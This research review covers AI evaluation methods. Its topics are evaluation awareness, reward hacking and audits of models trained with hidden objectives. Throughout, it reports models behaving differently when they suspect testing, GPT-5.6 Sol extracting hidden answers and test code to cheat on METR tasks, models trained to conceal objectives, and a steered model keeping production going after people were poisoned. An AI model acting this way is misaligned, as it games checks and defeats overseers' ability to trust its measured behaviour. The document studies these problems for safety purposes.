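*One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) shows why a tester who changes one input and gets the same answer can't conclude that the model ignores that input and uses the others.

Their model watches a video of a falling droplet beside a ruler and has to state its speed. The right answer is the number of pixels the droplet moves per frame ($m$), times the real length of a pixel according to the ruler ($c$), times the number of frames per second stated in the prompt ($f$). Khanbayov and colleagues consider models whose answers follow the formula

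$$\text{answer} = k\, m^{\theta_1} c^{\theta_2} f^{\theta_3},$$

where $k$ is a constant. An exponent of 1 means the model uses the input correctly, and 0 means it ignores it. If a tester multiplies the inputs by $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the answer changes by a factor $r$, with

$$\log r = \theta_1 \log a_1 + \theta_2 \log a_2 + \theta_3 \log a_3.$$

Each change to the video or prompt gives one equation. There are three unknown exponents, so the tester needs three independent equations. The table shows the factor by which the answer changes for four kinds of model. Enlarging the picture doubles the pixels the droplet covers and halves the real length each pixel represents, so the true speed stays the same.

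| Model | Double the lengths marked on the ruler | Double the size of the picture | Double the stated frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignores the ruler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores the frame rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the same answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Relabelling the ruler can't distinguish a model that ignores only the ruler from one that ignores everything and always gives the same answer. Neither model's answer would change, even if the tester multiplied the marked lengths by ten instead of two. Enlarging the picture does distinguish these two models, but it can't distinguish a model that does everything right from one that ignores everything, so a tester needs all three changes.

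This result covers only models that follow the formula, and Khanbayov and colleagues found that real models may not. When they relabelled the ruler by two different factors, one model's answers implied exponents with opposite signs. We have even less reason to expect such a formula for ordinary text. For example, a model might follow a professor's opinion on hard questions and ignore it on easy ones, and a test with only easy questions would miss this.

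Khanbayov and colleagues also calculate what a model could score without using the image. They asked models to read the scale of the ruler, which carried one of three labels, each used equally often. A model that did not use the image could be right at most a third of the time, by always giving the same one of the three values, so a score of 30 per cent would be no evidence that it reads rulers. The three vision-language models they tested scored close to zero, because they tended to give round numbers that matched none of the labels.

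### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that someone is testing it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research with OpenAI, compares an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run. The early version wrote about being in a test in 2.0 per cent of samples, and the late version did so in 20.6 per cent. The run trained the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the increase did not require anyone to teach the model about tests.

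In the same project, the researchers trained two OpenAI models not to break rules secretly. In o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, while the share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. Further experiments showed that o3 takes fewer covert actions when it reasons about being in a test. Apollo Research concludes that awareness may explain part of the improvement. But the samples that mentioned a test can account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points, even if every one of them would otherwise have contained a covert action. Awareness could be the main reason only if o3 recognised many other tests without mentioning them.

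Recent models mention a possible test far more often. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded in a safety test and in roughly similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

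Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

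Anthropic also looks for awareness in the model's activations. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts of safety tests, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness to something it chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives these figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card, the safety report that accompanied the release:

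| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview internally considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. That figure includes transcripts in which this didn't affect its choices, so it doesn't belong in the same series.

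A score of 6 doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticises the system card for offering almost no estimate of either. Other experiments have tried to measure the effect directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without an added line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This is a single task, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. But the comparison is unusually clean because only one line differed between the two conditions.

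Hints about monitoring have similar effects on older models. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes a study of ten models that had to follow a rule at the expense of some value, such as sympathy. When told that someone might monitor their answers, they followed the rule 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In Hsu and Arnesen's study of whether models respect warnings, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, probably because many of them misread the purpose of the test. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8 per cent when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text. This is a correlation,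 and clearer test cases may have made it easier both to guess the purpose and to behave correctly.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how awareness biases a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 2 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 per cent when it doesn't, and that it suspects one in 80 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real uses:

$$\text{tests: } 0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 3.6\%, \qquad \text{use: } 0.1 \times 2\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 9.2\%.$$

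The test would understate the real rate by more than half. If the 2 and 10 per cent were swapped, the test would overstate the rate. Counting only the cases in which the model didn't mention a test might not correct the error, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the cases it doesn't recognise as tests may differ from the rest in other ways.

More realistic tests are an obvious remedy, but they go out of date. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even tests built from real conversations can be distinguished from real use, because the simulated replies from software tools contain small inconsistencies.

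### When the score depends on the scorer's rules

Two tests of the same tendency can give very different rates. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the start-up Gray Swan, which measured how often models get a high score without doing the task. Across its 25 scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 did this 4.1 per cent of the time. In the benchmark that peralice works on, then unfinished, the same model cheated about 30 per cent of the time. Both figures may be accurate for the scenarios used, but neither shows how often Opus 5.5 cheats in general.

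Even with the same tasks and the same model, the scoring rule can determine the result. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate versions of its work that contained code to reveal the hidden tests.

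METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the highest of the three figures is almost seven working weeks. The lowest is little more than a long day. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

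Each rule has a different weakness as a measure of ability. If cheating counts as failure, a model that could have done the task honestly but took a shortcut gets no credit, so the result may be too low. If it counts as success, a model gets the same credit for finding the answer in a hidden file as for writing a difficult program. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

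METR believes that the amount of cheating also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions. To find out whether GPT-5.6 Sol could do the long tasks without cheating, a researcher would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. But METR could become more worried if it saw much less cheating in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low cheating rate could therefore come from an honest model or from one that hides its cheating better.

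## Comparing investigations with and without access to the internals

If a model rarely cheats in tests, its activations might show whether it is honest or just good at hiding its dishonesty. But nobody can check an investigator's verdict that an ordinary model is honest, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore train models, called model organisms, to have a particular secret and count how often investigators find it with and without access to the internals.

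### A blind search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed objective and had four teams with different kinds of access search for it. The objective was reward-model sycophancy, which means giving answers that a reward model scores well, whether or not they are good. A reward model is a second network that scores a model's answers during training. The researchers also trained the sycophantic model not to admit its objective.

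*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams identified it by inspecting active sparse autoencoder features, one of several methods in the experiment. The same project introduced a method that needs no access to the internals, in which the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. In that message, the model may reveal what it has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant.

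Three successes among four teams can't show how much access to the internals helped. Even if the only team to fail had also been the only one without access, chance alone would produce that match one time in four.

Access to the training data complicates the comparison further. The experiment inspired Sheshadri and colleagues to train models on documents that describe a behaviour. A team that can search such documents may find the objective written out, without looking at any activations. To separate the effects of the two kinds of access, researchers would need many teams in each of four groups (internals only, training data only, both, and neither).

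People can't repeat the search once they know the answer, so later experiments mostly use AI agents as investigators. Trenton Bricken and colleagues first did this in 2025 with the model from the Anthropic experiment.

### Internal tools against better questions

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All then received further training not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

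The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. This criterion is generous, since a real auditor would not know which of the ten to believe. Each condition had 16 runs per model, for a total of 896 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
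|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (internal) | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. Their advantage comes from the helper model, which writes many varied prompts and collects the replies. Without it, they scored about 35 per cent, no better than plain chat.

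Whether the five internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stricter training, the agent did nearly 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

A sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case. The model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose features for AI governance led it to ask about policy. But it did better with two of the text-only tools, finding the behaviour in 15 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped, but when the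 agent had the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic.

Useful evidence from a tool did not always lead the agent to the right guess. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming, yet the agent asked only generic questions about code. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools, so these results don't reliably show how much information the internals contain.

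In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that more directly. They trained 720 small models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Each question listed ten attributes, and the rule used between one and four of them. Some models also learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten answers from a model, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other answers.

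| Information given to the agent | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Also a circuit trace | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for an explanation worked best when its explanations were truthful. Otherwise, relevance patching, which estimates how much each attribute pushes the answer towards yes or no, worked best. Circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, did no better than using the ten answers alone.

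Other tools did poorly because they mostly showed that the model had read an attribute, not that the attribute had affected its decision. The logit lens, for example, converts activations from the middle of a model directly into next-token scores. In a sample of 80 models, the identity of the attribute explained 47 per cent of the variation in the lens's scores, and whether the rule used the attribute explained only 2 per cent more. For relevance patching, the figures were 3 and 56 per cent.

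The table also shows why a study of internal tools has to include good questioning. If a truthful explanation was available and the researchers had never asked for it, relevance patching would seem to add 6 points, although simply asking would have added nearly 9. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and they prove a limit on what any tool can add to the best possible accuracy:

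$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{I/2}.$$

Here $I$ is the information, in natural-log units, that the tool provides about the model's next answer beyond what the investigator learned from questioning. If $I$ is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If questioning has already revealed the whole rule, $I$ is zero and the tool adds nothing.

Internal tools do better when a model has learned to keep a specific fact secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced three types of model that conceal a word, an instruction or the user's gender. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three types.

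### Altered models and ordinary ones

All these results come from models with planted secrets. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave an unusually clear trace in its activations, which would make internal tools look better than they are.

Szablewski and colleagues tested this by giving small models the same quirk through different kinds of training. In one group the quirk was a preference for Italian dishes, and in another it was a set of false beliefs about baking cakes. Nearly all the models in a group showed their quirk about equally often, so any difference in how easily tools found it should come from the training. In most cases, the quirk was much easier to find after some kinds of training than after others. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into part of the model's original training, often made it harder to find. Quirks were generally much harder still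 to find in models that learned them by imitating another model's replies.

The main tests also compared each altered model's activations with those of the model it was made from. Someone investigating an ordinary model may have no version from before the problem arose.

The bias can also go the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training had damaged the *Pando* models, which scored 86 per cent as high as the unaltered model on a test of chat quality. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but the damage may partly explain the lens's poor results in *Pando*.

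They also trained 163 models with biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. All three internal tools helped an agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made an age bias harder to find. Even within one study, a tool's usefulness depended on which secret the agent was looking for. Nobody can yet convert a success rate on altered models into one for a chat assistant.

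### Suppressing the recognition of a test

In 2025 Anthropic examined the internals of a model it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes features that became more active over the course of training on tests designed to elicit bad behaviour. One of them responds to "fake or suspicious content". To find out whether such features affect behaviour, the researchers inhibited them and ran the tests again.

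In one test, the model had to run an industrial site under pressure to put production first. Normally it wrote that this looked like a test and refused to continue. With the feature inhibited, it kept maximising production even after a report that arsenic in the river had poisoned 47 people. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a commentary on interpretability research, reports second-hand that, more broadly, steering raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0 to 8 per cent. Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering made the model mention tests less often but only sometimes increased misaligned responses.

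The experiment supports the claim that these features can influence the model's behaviour in tests, but it doesn't show how much they normally do. Inhibiting a feature may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself. To study the features' normal influence, Anthropic took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model without altering any activations. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which would be misaligned only slightly better than chance.

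Inhibiting the feature may also have affected more than the recognition of tests. A forged invoice is also suspicious content, so inhibiting the feature might cause the model to miss real fraud or danger. Anthropic adds that recognising a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles, without any intent to deceive. With the feature inhibited, the model still behaved about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, or better.

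The same ambiguity came up with a later model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of tests made it modestly more willing to help with misuse. This may mean that the model is less careful in real use than in tests. But wondering whether a request is a test may also be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. thezvi also reports that steering reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced its unstated awareness.

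Research on other models gives more reason for caution about what these directions represent. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy features raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering it with scheming features. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that a probe for awareness may detect the prompt's format instead. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation changed its behaviour more than steering did.

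Researchers could test the explanations by inhibiting the feature while the model handles realistic fraud or misuse that it doesn't take for a test. If the model becomes more compliant there too, the feature does more than recognise tests. Inhibiting random directions by the same amount would show whether any disturbance has this effect.

### What interpretability can assure

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2025 for interpretability as a check on AI models. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* agrees with him that there is "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, although expert testers had said the model felt off. Goodfire thinks interpretability tools could have helped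 them find out why.

That is plausible, but the agent in *AuditBench* reliably found flattery, among other behaviours, through ordinary chat, so better questions might have been enough. Amodei's argument is stronger for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, because its activations might still reveal what it is doing.

Neel Nanda argued in the same year that interpretability will not reliably find deception by itself. The comparisons so far support him, though text-only methods are not reliable either. One reply is that an unreliable method can still be useful if it catches what others miss. Suppose questioning finds 60 per cent of hidden behaviours and an internal tool finds 50 per cent. Together they find 80 per cent if their failures are independent, but only 60 per cent if the tool finds nothing that questioning misses. *AuditBench* doesn't show which case is closer to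 the truth, because it didn't combine internal tools with the best text-only ones.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott questioned the whole programme of explaining models through their mechanisms. The poor results for circuit tracing in *Pando* give these doubts some support. Goodfire replies that researchers can measure everything in a model and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with living things. It adds that the field is young, with perhaps fewer than 150 full-time researchers in 2025. But ARC had the same access to its 432-parameter network and still could not fully explain it. A more modest reply is that internal evidence can be useful without a full explanation. In *Pando*, relevance patching improved predictions by showing which attributes mattered, though it didn't reveal the whole rule.

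Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

### The least evidence for five claims

An investigator would need at least the following to support each claim:

| Claim about a model | Least evidence that would support it | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| It can do X | One success on a new task that is too hard to pass by luck | How often it succeeds |
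| It has stored X | Repeated correct answers to a prompt from which X can't be guessed or worked out | Whether it can recall X from other prompts |
| It cannot do X | A limit that holds however it behaves, such as too few parameters to store the necessary facts | Whether it could do X with outside tools or notes |
| It computes X by method Y | Changes to internal steps that produce the particular new answers Y predicts and rival methods don't, on new inputs, plus evidence that these steps account for most of its performance | Whether it uses another method on other inputs |
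| It will not do X in use | For "rarely", a large random sample of real use without X. For "never", a proof from the weights that covers every possible input, which nobody has for a large language model | For "rarely", whether the model or its use will change |
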